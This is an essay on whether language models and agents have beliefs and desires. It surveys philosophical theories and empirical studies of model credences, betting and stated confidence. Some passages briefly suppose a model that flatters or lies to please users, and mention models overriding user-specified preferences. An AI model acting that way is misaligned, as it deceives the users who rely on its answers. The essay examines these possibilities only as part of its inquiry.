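Even if a language model's sentences have content, the model may not have beliefs. Whether it does depends on what it takes to have one. Some philosophers think a belief is a particular kind of state inside the believer. Others think it is a readiness to act and react in certain ways. Still others think a system has beliefs if attributing them to it makes good enough sense of what it does.

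In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) focus more on what they call language agents than on ordinary chatbots, which reply to text with text. In a language agent, ordinary software calls a language model repeatedly and keeps a file of what has happened. Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent started with a description of its job, relationships and goals. The software wrote the agent's observations into its file in plain English, and the model used the file to plan each day. One agent aimed to give a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do there and changed its plans to fit their answers.

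### A sentence in the head

Jerry Fodor held that people have beliefs by having sentences in their heads. The sentences are not in English but in a "language of thought" that belongs to the brain. His condition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, covers any attitude that a creature $O$ might have towards a proposition $P$. For each attitude there is a relation $R$ such that:

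$$O \text{ has the attitude towards } P \iff O \text{ bears } R \text{ to an inner representation that means that } P$$

This view is called representationalism. The relation $R$ is a role, which consists of what usually causes the representation and what it usually causes. The woman in Leeds and the gardener who wants rain both have an inner sentence that means it is raining. She formed hers by looking out of the window, and together with her wish to stay dry, it leads her to fetch the umbrella. The gardener's did not come from looking at anything, and it would lead him to make it rain if he knew how.

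Fodor's theory explains how one thought can cause another that logically follows from it. If you believe that the match will be cancelled if it rains, and you see rain, you will normally conclude that the match is cancelled. A computer can do something similar by following a rule to write "Q" whenever it has both "if P then Q" and "P". The rule works by the shapes of the symbols, whatever they mean. If beliefs are inner sentences, a brain could reason in the same way. Fodor also thought that beliefs and desires must be real because everyday predictions based on them succeed so often. In his example, John wants rain and believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car, so we expect him to wash it.

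The theory has trouble with the number of things people believe. To use Daniel Dennett's example, you have presumably believed for years that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, but your brain is unlikely to have stored a sentence about it. A representationalist can say that you only had sentences from which you would have inferred it, but then some beliefs are just a readiness to draw a conclusion. Dennett also described a designer's remark that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and useful, but no part of the program represented that rule. The tendency resulted from many other rules working together.

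A state can also have content without being a belief. The station's computer stores the departure time of the 10:25 train and uses it to show the right words on the board, but few people would say that the computer believes anything about the train. A person can represent something without believing it, as when Russell asked people to suppose that a tiger was coming along the street. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know which proposition the system represents, we still need to know whether it believes it, wants it or is only supposing it. This is especially hard to determine for a language model, because much of the text it processes is fiction, argument or quotation.

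*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) discusses five conditions that philosophers have placed on representing the world. A system's inner states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and take part in reasoning of a familiar kind. They must also resemble each other in ways that match resemblances in the world, as places on a map do, and come from some process of selection. To illustrate the second condition, suppose a researcher finds the activations that seem to mark "these" as plural in "I ate these" and edits them to singular. If "apple" then becomes more probable than "apples" as the next word, the model was using those activations.

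Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions and therefore represent the world. They admit that some conditions are a matter of degree and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. But they do not conclude that models have beliefs. A state that represents rain is not doing what a belief does if it affects the answer when a user words the question one way but not when she words it another way. They think representationalists will find it easier than other philosophers to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model.

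Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident about language agents. The sentences in a Smallville agent's file are true or false, they affect the agent's behavior, and we can use them to predict that behavior. The agents therefore seem to fit Fodor's theory very literally, with English as their language of thought.

However, nobody has to read the sentences in Fodor's theory. They have their content in their own right, whereas the sentences in the file mean what they do because they are in English. Consider a man who can't form new memories and writes "The party is at five" in a notebook. The note will get him to the party only if he understands it and believes it when he reads it. If the model understands the agent's file, we should be asking about the states inside the model. If it does not, the file is closer to the station's recording. (Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that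 such a notebook can be part of a person's mind, but its owner already had many beliefs that were not in the notebook.)

### A readiness to act

Dispositionalists hold that believing or wanting something consists in having certain dispositions, and they don't require any particular state inside the believer. On Robert Stalnaker's version, you want something if you are inclined to do what would get it if your beliefs were true. You believe that it is raining if you are inclined to do what would get you what you want if it were raining and your other beliefs were true. You can have the inclination without acting on it, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking.

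These definitions explain belief and desire in terms of each other. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel hoped to define each attitude by behaviour alone but failed because, as with the umbrella, what people do also depends on what they want. Stalnaker does not need such a definition, because on his view a person's beliefs and desires together have to fit the whole pattern of what they are inclined to do.

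One argument for this view is that we attribute beliefs to people without knowing what is going on inside their heads, and people did so for thousands of years while mistaken about where the mind was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, or a future AI, that fits into human society and seems to hold subtle opinions about the American constitution, next year's investments and how to keep the in-laws happy at holidays. Most of us would probably accept that it had those opinions, whatever it was made of.

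But behaviour doesn't always show what someone believes. A president's flatterer might act in every way as if she thought him wise while believing he is a fool, and a completely paralysed patient still has many beliefs despite being unable to show them. Gilbert Ryle and, more recently, Eric Schwitzgebel therefore counted inclinations to think and feel, as well as to act, as part of having a belief. The flatterer, for example, is inclined to plan privately for the collapse of the president's government and would not be surprised if it happened.

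On Schwitzgebel's view, someone believes something to the extent that they fit the typical pattern for that belief, so there can be cases in between. In one of his examples, a man reads that the bridge he takes to work will be closed. The next morning he sets off for the bridge as usual, though if you had asked him at breakfast, he would have said it was closed. Schwitzgebel thinks we should describe how the man is inclined to act and think, rather than insist that he either believes or does not believe that the bridge is open.

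A chatbot fits parts of the pattern very well. It can phrase the claim that it is raining in many ways, infer that the streets are wet and recommend an umbrella. But it doesn't go outdoors, and if it has no experiences, it can't feel surprise. On Schwitzgebel's view, it would then be at most a borderline believer. The comparison with the flatterer is also worrying, because post-training rewards models for replies that people like.

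Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrower versions of dispositionalism, which leave out feelings, and they think that language agents clearly have beliefs by this standard. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could know that its members had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. We also don't need to consider feelings to distinguish the flatterer from an admirer, because their private conclusions already differ. However, the narrower versions are very permissive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a simple program could count as having beliefs if it has learned to respond to changes around it so as to reach its goal.

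### Making sense of a system

Interpretationists agree with dispositionalists that no special inner structure is necessary, but they start from the position of someone trying to understand the system. Dennett held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To predict it, we work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose. We then expect it to do what would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

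Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who begins with no knowledge of a speaker's language or opinions and has to work out both at once. If the speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, this is evidence that the words mean that it is raining, but only if he usually notices the rain and says what he thinks. Davidson held that there is nothing more to a speaker's beliefs and meanings than a fully informed interpreter could learn. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while David Lewis's interpreter starts with all the physical facts about the person, including facts about what is inside the person's head.

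The intentional stance seems to work on too many things. We could say that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett replied that a system has beliefs only if the intentional stance explains it better than treating it as a physical object or as a device with a purpose. A description of the thermostat's metal strip and switch leaves nothing to explain. We cannot describe the woman in Leeds so simply. If she tells a friend that she will be at the station at ten, he can predict where she will be without knowing anything about her brain. A scientist who could track all her nerve cells would still miss something if he didn't notice that she was keeping an appointment.

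The best-known objection to theories of this kind comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981), which describes a machine that stores conversations. Programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine stores them all. When a person types a line, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. Its replies are as good as those of an intelligent person, but it seems to have no more intelligence than a jukebox. Block concluded that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do while only one of them is intelligent, because they produce their behaviour in different ways.

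The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who discusses the argument in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), replies that no such machine could pass a proper test of conversation, because the list would be too long. If each word of a sensible conversation could be followed by only ten others, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. So anything in the actual world that talks sensibly for an hour is not looking up its replies, and its behaviour remains good evidence of intelligence.

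This answers someone who doubts the evidence, but Block was objecting to a claim about what intelligence is. A definition of intelligence should be correct for impossible machines too. An interpretationist could accept that the machine has beliefs, or say that the thoughts behind its replies were the programmers', as the thought behind the station's announcement was the employee's. A better answer is to adopt something like Lewis's version. An interpreter who can look inside the machine and finds a list has a simple way to explain every reply without mentioning beliefs. But this means giving up the idea that only behaviour matters. A language model contains no such list, but it might still rely on shortcuts that good answers would not reveal.

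### Is there enough to interpret?

Goldstein and Levinstein think the main question about interpretationism is whether models do enough, and do it consistently enough, for beliefs and desires to be the best explanation of their behavior. They do not think it matters that a chatbot can only produce text, because a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments in which models played games about dividing money. GPT-4 asked for a smaller share when receiving an offer if it had earlier played the role of making one, which suggests that it was taking the other player's position into account.

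The published version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper adds a discussion of coding agents to the 2024 preprint. A coding agent can divide a large task into parts, write and test programs in many files, and try something else when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications in saying, as is natural, that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. The user supplies the agent's goal, the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its apparent values may be a patchwork of habits left by training and instructions. They also removed a sentence from the introduction which said that a system with both inner representations and dispositions to act would have beliefs and desires. They still think that the evidence for representation in language models is strong and that the evidence for beliefs and desires is inconclusive.

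The first two complications seem less serious than the third. An employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it. A man with severe amnesia still has beliefs about the room he is in, and an agent that keeps a file between sessions, as the Smallville agents did, retains information that he would lose. But if a system has only a patchwork of habits, attributing a goal to it will stop helping us predict its behavior as soon as its situation changes.

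Murray Shanahan raises the related objection that a small change in the wording of a prompt can make a language model behave quite differently. An interpreter may then have to attribute opposite beliefs to the model to explain its answers to two versions of the same prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, one that wants to write a poem, say, and another that wants to win at chess. Or there might be a single agent with a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, that says different things to different people because it is willing to lie.

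The first reply implies that believers can be very short-lived, though interpretationism does not require a believer to last for any particular length of time. The second reply needs independent support, because a desire to please could explain almost any answer after the fact. It would be more convincing if it let us predict when the model will contradict itself.

DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, rejects the interpretationist approach. He argues that it commits us to saying that the chess computer Deep Blue knew how to play chess, although it may just have been processing data about positions. He thinks that words like "believe" refer to the psychological and neural states of living things, and that applying them to AI systems causes confusion even when it produces good predictions. He proposes neutral terms instead, such as "B-state" for a state that takes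 a query, consults the system's stored information and produces an answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

An interpretationist will not accept that "believe" refers to neural states, since people used the word successfully long before anyone knew about neurons. DeVita needs an argument that it does refer to neural states, and the argument cannot assume that interpretationism is false. His warning about confusion is still reasonable, because a reader who hears that a system "believes" something may also suppose that it worries about being wrong.

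### From one answer to a whole mind

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), think that it is a mistake to begin with a theory of belief. They start from an observation that almost anyone would make, which is that ChatGPT answers questions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their conclusion that it is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires and knowledge. They reach it through connections between one mental capacity and another, roughly as follows:

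1. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions.
2. Something that can answer a wide range of questions knows things, and whatever it knows it also believes.
3. Answering is an action, and whoever acts has intentions.
4. Whoever has intentions also has desires, or there would be nothing for the actions to achieve.

An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on a disputed theory. We usually conclude that a pharmacist knows about drugs because she answers our questions well, without first settling what knowledge is. Cappelen and Dever also point out that people hallucinate, reason badly and fail to carry out their plans, so it would be unfair to deny that a model has a mind because it sometimes does the same.

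But "answers" can mean more than one thing. The departure board answers the question of when the next train leaves, and a slip of paper from Searle's Chinese room answers a question about a hamburger. In this sense an answer only has to contain the right information, so we can't infer that the board knows anything. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people converse for reasons. They ask questions because they want to know something and believe the other person may be able to tell them, and they answer for similar reasons. If answering involves wanting and believing, then when we say that ChatGPT answers questions, we go beyond what we observe and assume what Cappelen and Dever set out to prove.

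They could reply that we do not check for desires before saying that a pharmacist has answered us. That is true, but we already know that pharmacists are people, and these capacities normally go together in people. They might not in an unfamiliar system. A chatbot, for example, might have reliable information about drugs but no reason of its own to pass it on. The argument is better as a challenge than as a proof, because the sceptic then has to say which connection fails and why. This is easy to do for the departure board, which can answer only one kind of question and can do nothing else with the information. It is much harder to do for a system that can explain its answer, apply it to a new case and withdraw it when someone finds a mistake.

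### Consciousness, evidence and having something at stake

Other philosophers require more of believers than the main theories do. Searle held that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. The woman in Leeds can believe that her umbrella is in the hall while she is thinking about lunch, because the belief could become conscious. On his view, if language models cannot be conscious, they have no beliefs, however well they reason.

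People probably have some attitudes that they could never bring to mind. For example, linguists have spent decades trying to work out rules of grammar that every speaker follows. If speakers know these rules, as some linguists claim, their knowledge is not even potentially conscious in any ordinary sense. Searle would deny that it is knowledge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that most theories of belief do not require consciousness. Such a requirement is also hard to apply, since there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

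A more modest demand is that a believer respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein report Grace Helton's argument for it. If you believe something, you ought to give it up when you meet strong enough evidence against it. But you are only obliged to do what you can do, so if you can't change your mind about something, you don't really believe it. This seems to rule out language models, because their weights stay the same after training.

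Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can respond to evidence in its context window. If the user says that she is looking at a dry street in Leeds, the model may stop producing "It is raining". They suggest that models might therefore have beliefs during a conversation but no lasting beliefs in their weights. It would be odd for a model to have beliefs about this afternoon's weather in Leeds but none about the capital of Germany until someone mentions it. An agent that can save notes to a file is less odd, because it can record a correction and use it next week.

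Shanahan has similarly argued that a bare language model does not have beliefs in the full sense, since it cannot check its words against the world. This objection is stronger against the model without weather data than against the one that retrieves a report, and a person who reads the same report usually believes it without going outside to check.

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". It matters to the woman in Leeds whether she is right about the rain, because she may get wet. Nothing comparable can happen to a chatbot. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie denies that GPT-4o had emotions or the typical human kinds of belief and desire. Searle, too, thought belief was part of the life of an animal.

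People also have beliefs about things that do not matter to them. The woman may believe that it is sunny in Cairo without caring whether it is. A defender of the demanding view would say that she can have such idle beliefs only because she cares about other things. That may be how people come to have beliefs, but it is not obvious why a system couldn't have only idle ones. Having something at stake seems more important for desire than for belief.

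### Wanting and intending

Beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, so a system might have one without the other. Suppose a base model contains accurate representations of thousands of facts and uses them to continue texts, but no state in it works like a goal. Fodor's theory seems to allow that this model has beliefs but no desires, although Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that beliefs could play their role without any desires. Stalnaker and the interpretationists explain belief and desire together, so they can't allow a system to have only beliefs.

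Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" are a possible counterexample to Stalnaker's view. These imagined creatures are rooted to the ground and cannot move or act in any other way, but they notice the weather, form beliefs about what it will do next and hope for sunshine. If such creatures are possible, they have desires but no inclination to act on them. A dispositionalist has to say that they would act if they could, which is hard to make sense of for a creature that has never had any means of acting.

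By contrast, the steps taken by an agent that uses tools can have little in common except their goal. Suppose a couple asks an agent with access to email and a weather service to move their outdoor wedding under cover if rain is likely. The forecast changes to rain. The agent writes to a marquee hire firm and gets no reply. It tries a second firm, finds the price too high and books the village hall. If the hall then cancels, we can predict from the agent's goal that it will look for another building, which we could not predict from a fixed list of its movements. The party in Smallville is a real example. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal of a party, little would connect the agent's many conversations that day.

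Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a goal of this kind depends on the user's instructions. That may be a reason to describe the goal differently, but not to deny that the agent has it. If the couple tells the agent that the wedding is off, it will presumably stop looking for a hall. So perhaps it only wanted to do what they asked, and never wanted a dry wedding for its own sake. We can test this by varying the instructions and observing what the agent does.

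Some theories say that having a desire takes more than this. According to the hedonic theory, you want something only if you are disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to you that you have it, so an agent that feels nothing wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone might act from duty, and want to do so, without any pleasure. They also discuss Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in having the radios on. We would naturally say that he has a compulsion and doesn't really want the radios on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that this is because his disposition isn't connected with the rest of his aims. When an agent books a hall because it has worked out that this will keep the guests dry, the booking is connected with a further aim. But the agent's most basic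 aim may have no such connection, which would make the agent more like the man with the radios.

Intending something is different from wanting it. The woman in Leeds may want to spend the evening at the cinema and also want to stay at home, but she can't sensibly intend both. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is a commitment to a plan. Once she intends to go to the cinema, she stops weighing the alternatives, works out which bus to take and turns down an invitation to dinner.

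Coding agents often write out a plan and then follow it, which looks like Bratman's kind of commitment. We would need to know that the plan guides what they do, since the steps in a model's chain of thought sometimes have little to do with its answer. One test would be to secretly change a step in the plan and see whether the agent acts differently when it reaches that step. A chatbot that answers a single question may have an aim while it produces the sentence, which is all that Searle's account of meaning requires, but it has little opportunity to stick to a plan. So the case for intentions is stronger for agents than for chatbots, even if both run on the same model.

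### Doing without beliefs

Perhaps nobody has beliefs, as eliminativists argue. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that talk of beliefs and desires is a poor theory of how people work, because it has hardly improved since ancient Greece and explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness. Scientists have abandoned other old theories along with the things those theories posited, such as witches and phlogiston. Eliminativists predict that a mature science of the brain will do the same with propositional attitudes.

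In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon described a small neural network that had learned to judge whether each of sixteen sentences was true. Every weight in the network helped it judge many of the sentences, so no separate part stored the information that dogs have fur. But when we say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it was raining, and not because she believed it was Tuesday, we seem to assume that these beliefs are separate states and that only one of them led her to take it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if the brain stores information as the network did, there are no such states. Dispositionalists can accept this about the brain and still hold that people have beliefs, because they never claimed that each belief is a separate part of the brain.

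Eliminativists have to explain why a false theory predicts people's behaviour so well, which was Fodor's reason for rejecting the view. Even if eliminativism is true, it gives no reason to treat people and language models differently. If nobody has beliefs, neither language models nor the woman in Leeds has any, and we would need another way to describe how she differs from the station's loudspeaker.

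A more common view is that people have beliefs but a model's beliefs are a useful fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies the idea of make-believe to our conversations with chatbots. We may say that the wedding agent "thinks the hall is free" the way a child says that a tree stump is a bear. We can reason correctly within the game without supposing that there is a bear. The game can also have practical uses. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes attributing attitudes to language models to find ways of influencing them, as we do with people.

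Dennett would object that if the agent does everything it would do if it thought the hall was free, no further fact could make the thought real. But a false theory can make excellent predictions. Sailors navigated for centuries as if the stars were fixed to a sphere turning round the earth. We don't conclude that the sphere exists, because we can explain why their method worked without it. A fictionalist could similarly argue that language models learned from text by people who had beliefs and desires, so their output follows the patterns that beliefs and desires produce in people. That would explain why we might predict the output by pretending that models have beliefs and desires too.

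That may be the right explanation, but it needs more support than the one about the sailors. Training on human text explains why the patterns are in the output, but not how the model produces them. It might use states that play the same roles as beliefs. A child's beliefs aren't fictional just because she learned to reason by listening to her parents.

Chalmers makes a proposal, discussed by DeVita, that avoids having to settle this. He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as we would interpret a believer's, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Language models can then have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires even if they have no experiences and no minds. DeVita objects that explanations using these terms are hollow, because they use psychological words without describing what happens inside the system. But we often explain things before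 we know how they work. For example, a doctor can correctly say that a drug relieves pain before anyone knows how it does so.

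## Evidence from what models say and do

The woman in Leeds who believes that it is raining tells her flatmate so, takes her umbrella and would turn down a bet that the pavement is dry. Someone who heard only what she said could have predicted her other behaviour. If a language model has beliefs, its behaviour should be consistent in a similar way. One correct answer is very weak evidence of this. The evidence would be better if attributing a single underlying belief to the model let an observer predict many different answers and choices, including kinds the observer has not yet seen from the model.

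Researchers have sometimes used a weaker standard for belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counts a model as believing a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked directly. By this standard models can have fairly coherent beliefs, but the paper concedes that this result means little to anyone who rejects the standard. One reason to reject it is that someone flattering a president can also answer direct questions consistently without believing the answers.

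Most of the recent studies concern credence, a degree of belief given as a number between 0 and 1. The woman's credence that it is raining is close to 1, while someone who has only heard a forecast might have a credence of 0.6. Credences are convenient to study because decision theory has precise rules for how they should affect choices.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on three kinds of case. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged whether the average result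 would be higher under one condition than the other.

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases of each kind, with sixteen prompts per case. In three prompts, they asked the model how likely the thing in question was, as a number, a point on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. In the other thirteen, they asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to set its own standard for saying yes, four gave a probability above which it should say yes, four offered a bet, and four stated how much worse a miss was than a false alarm.

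The last three groups matched each other. Anyone who only wants the best average result should make the same choice when told to screen at a probability of one third or more, when offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, and when told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that behind all sixteen answers to a case there was one hidden number $z$, the model's credence. For a yes-or-no decision $a$, where $a=1$ means yes, they assumed that

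$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\text{logit}(z),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each decision prompt has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. $\beta$ fixes how sharply the decision depends on the credence. If $\beta$ is large, the model almost always answers no below a threshold credence and yes above it. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together fix that threshold. Smolin and Wilder required $\beta$ to be positive, so that a higher credence always makes a yes more likely. Without a restriction of this kind, the theory would rule nothing out, because a single number can in principle encode any pattern of answers. They also assumed that the probabilities a model states scatter around $z$ itself, which fixes the scale of $z$.

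They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from most of the cases and held out about a fifth for testing. For each test case they hid the thirteen decisions, inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood, and predicted the decisions. Then they did the reverse. One measure, concordance, is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The other, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

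For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and $R^2$ between 60 and 90 per cent. Less capable models scored much lower, because their decisions rose with $z$ only weakly and noisily. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers and another with more flexible curves. Neither predicted noticeably better, so one hidden number seems to have been enough.

### New wordings and new subjects

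An observer who has already seen hundreds of a model's bets might predict the next one without thinking about beliefs. Smolin and Wilder therefore made the test harder. They estimated the equation from two of the three matched groups (thresholds, bets and costs) and predicted the third, or estimated it from two subjects and predicted decisions about the third, or changed both at once. To do this they used the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every prompt and added the threshold $\tau$ that the prompt implied:

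$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a=1\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,[\text{logit}(z)-\text{logit}(\tau)]$$

Concordance for the strongest models stayed close to 1 in these tests, and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. So someone who had seen such a model make decisions only about patients and experiments could predict fairly well how it would bet on a werewolf, given some of its other answers about the same game. Predictions for weaker models became considerably worse.

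A single stated probability was also surprisingly informative. For the best models, it had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran 2026) found that a model's stated confidence follows its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. But people are also committed to their false beliefs, so a report that follows commitment could still be a good measure of belief.

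The weaker models showed framing effects, making different decisions when the same problem was worded differently. They often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to say yes to the equivalent question about thresholds. The strongest models showed almost no framing effects. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even a weaker model's answers depend on something like a shared degree of belief, but that the model may not hold it as a probability and may convert it badly when a prompt requires one.

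All sixteen prompts told the model to give its reasoning first. A model could therefore have estimated a probability from scratch in the text each time and compared it with the threshold, as people sometimes do. The agreement between its answers would then depend on whether it reached a similar estimate each time, which Smolin and Wilder also tested.

### Reasoning about one case several times

They took thirty cases of each kind and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each case. They then continued each passage five times with a request for a probability, giving 25 stated probabilities per case. About half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a case was associated with which passage the answer followed. If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same passage would be no more alike than answers that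 followed different ones.

In a second experiment they sampled twenty passages for each case and used all sixteen prompts after each one. Answers that followed one passage usually predicted other answers after the same passage better than they predicted answers after a different one, sometimes by a wide margin. The predictions across passages still kept some of their success. This is what we would expect if the weights gave every conversation a similar starting point and the reasoning then moved it. (Whether the belief then belongs to the weights or to the particular conversation is a separate question.)

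Smolin and Wilder take this to show that a model's beliefs change as it deliberates. But it may show only that models tend to produce text consistent with what is already in the context window. Presenting the same passage as the opinion of another model or a doctor might help distinguish the two explanations. If the stated probability followed the passage just as closely, there would be less reason to call the passage a change of mind.

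### A refused bet

Suppose a model states that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of kidney disease. A separate prompt then offers a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, and the model declines. By the model's own figure, the bet has an expected gain of

$$0.6\times 2-0.4\times 1=0.8\text{ points}$$

and is worth taking at any probability above one third. It is tempting to conclude that there was no belief behind the 60 per cent.

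But a single refusal may be chance. With $z=0.6$, $\tau=1/3$ and $\alpha=0$, the second equation gives an acceptance rate of about 96 per cent if $\beta=3$, but only 75 per cent if $\beta=1$. When $\beta=1$, the model's decisions depend only loosely on its credence, so we should expect it to refuse the bet one time in four even though its credence is 0.6.

If the model refuses nearly every time, it may be averse to losing, though it would have to weigh a lost point more than three times as heavily as a gained one, since $0.6\times 2=0.4\times 3$. Or post-training may have made it reluctant to recommend bets, especially on people's illnesses. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones the user had specified. A refusal of this kind would be evidence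 of something like a desire rather than a belief.

The fault could also lie in the arithmetic or the stated figure. If post-training had rewarded cautious medical advice, for example, the model might overstate the risk of disease while acting on a credence below one third. The two prompts would also have produced separate passages of reasoning, in which the model may have reached different estimates.

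Offering more bets would rule out some of these explanations. If the model refuses to risk a point to win two but accepts the same risk to win four, it is behaving as if it had a lower credence or disliked losses, and either hypothesis can predict what it will do with other patients. If it repeatedly accepts the bet that wins two and refuses one that wins nine, no credence can explain its choices, unless it prefers fewer points to more.

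People also refuse good bets. In the blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts how an audience member objected to the word "beliefs" in a talk about language models making medical decisions. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. That is a fair answer to someone who demands perfect coherence, but it doesn't establish how much incoherence would rule out having beliefs.

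### Bets against the model's own forecast

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and found a great deal of incoherence and inconsistency.

Their first test concerned Bayes' theorem, which fixes how a credence should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose you think a patient has a 30 per cent chance of diabetes. You also think that a certain test result has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if she has diabetes and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. Once you learn that the result has occurred, your credence should be

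$$\frac{0.3\times 0.6}{0.3\times 0.6+0.7\times 0.2}\approx 0.56$$

Pal and colleagues gave the models some of a patient's measurements and then the rest, and each time read their credence that the patient had diabetes from the probabilities of the tokens "T" and "F". They also obtained the models' estimates of how likely the new evidence was with and without diabetes, and used these to calculate what the second credence should have been. The average squared gap between the calculated and actual credences was 0.06 for Llama, which did best, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Taking the square root, even Llama's credence typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 percentage points.

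Few doctors could say how likely a whole set of measurements is, so some of this gap may come from poor answers to a strange question. But that would not explain why, for every model except GPT-4o, the credence after the extra evidence predicted the actual diagnosis less well than the credence before it.

The second test used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues asked each model for the probability of an event, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Most models could bet correctly on simple things like a fair coin. On the Metaculus questions, no model bet on the side its own probability favoured in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more often than not.

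One possible cause is that the models backed whichever outcome they thought likelier, which is not always the right bet. If you think an event has a 60 per cent chance and the market price implies 80 per cent, you should bet against it, because "no" is selling for 20 and you think it is worth 40. A model that bet on the event would still be acting on its credence, though clumsily. Pal and colleagues also found that each model mostly chose the same sides when they changed how it was supposed to value money, with a correlation of around 0.85 to 0.9. This means that something stable governed the bets, other than the probability the model had given.

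In a third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A sensible speaker gives up an answer more readily when she is less sure of it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always followed this pattern, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when confidence was measured by token probabilities, meaning it more often gave up the answers it was surer of.

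### Knowing more than the stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that don't require guessing a model's preferences. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on two sets of real patient data, about heart disease and diabetes, and two artificial sets, about feverish and crying children. The model gave the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

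A model might give each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnose it in only some of them. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the rest. If they are more likely to be ill, the model's decisions depended on information that the stated probability left out. This holds for any preferences that depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, as long as the model's choices are at least roughly rational.

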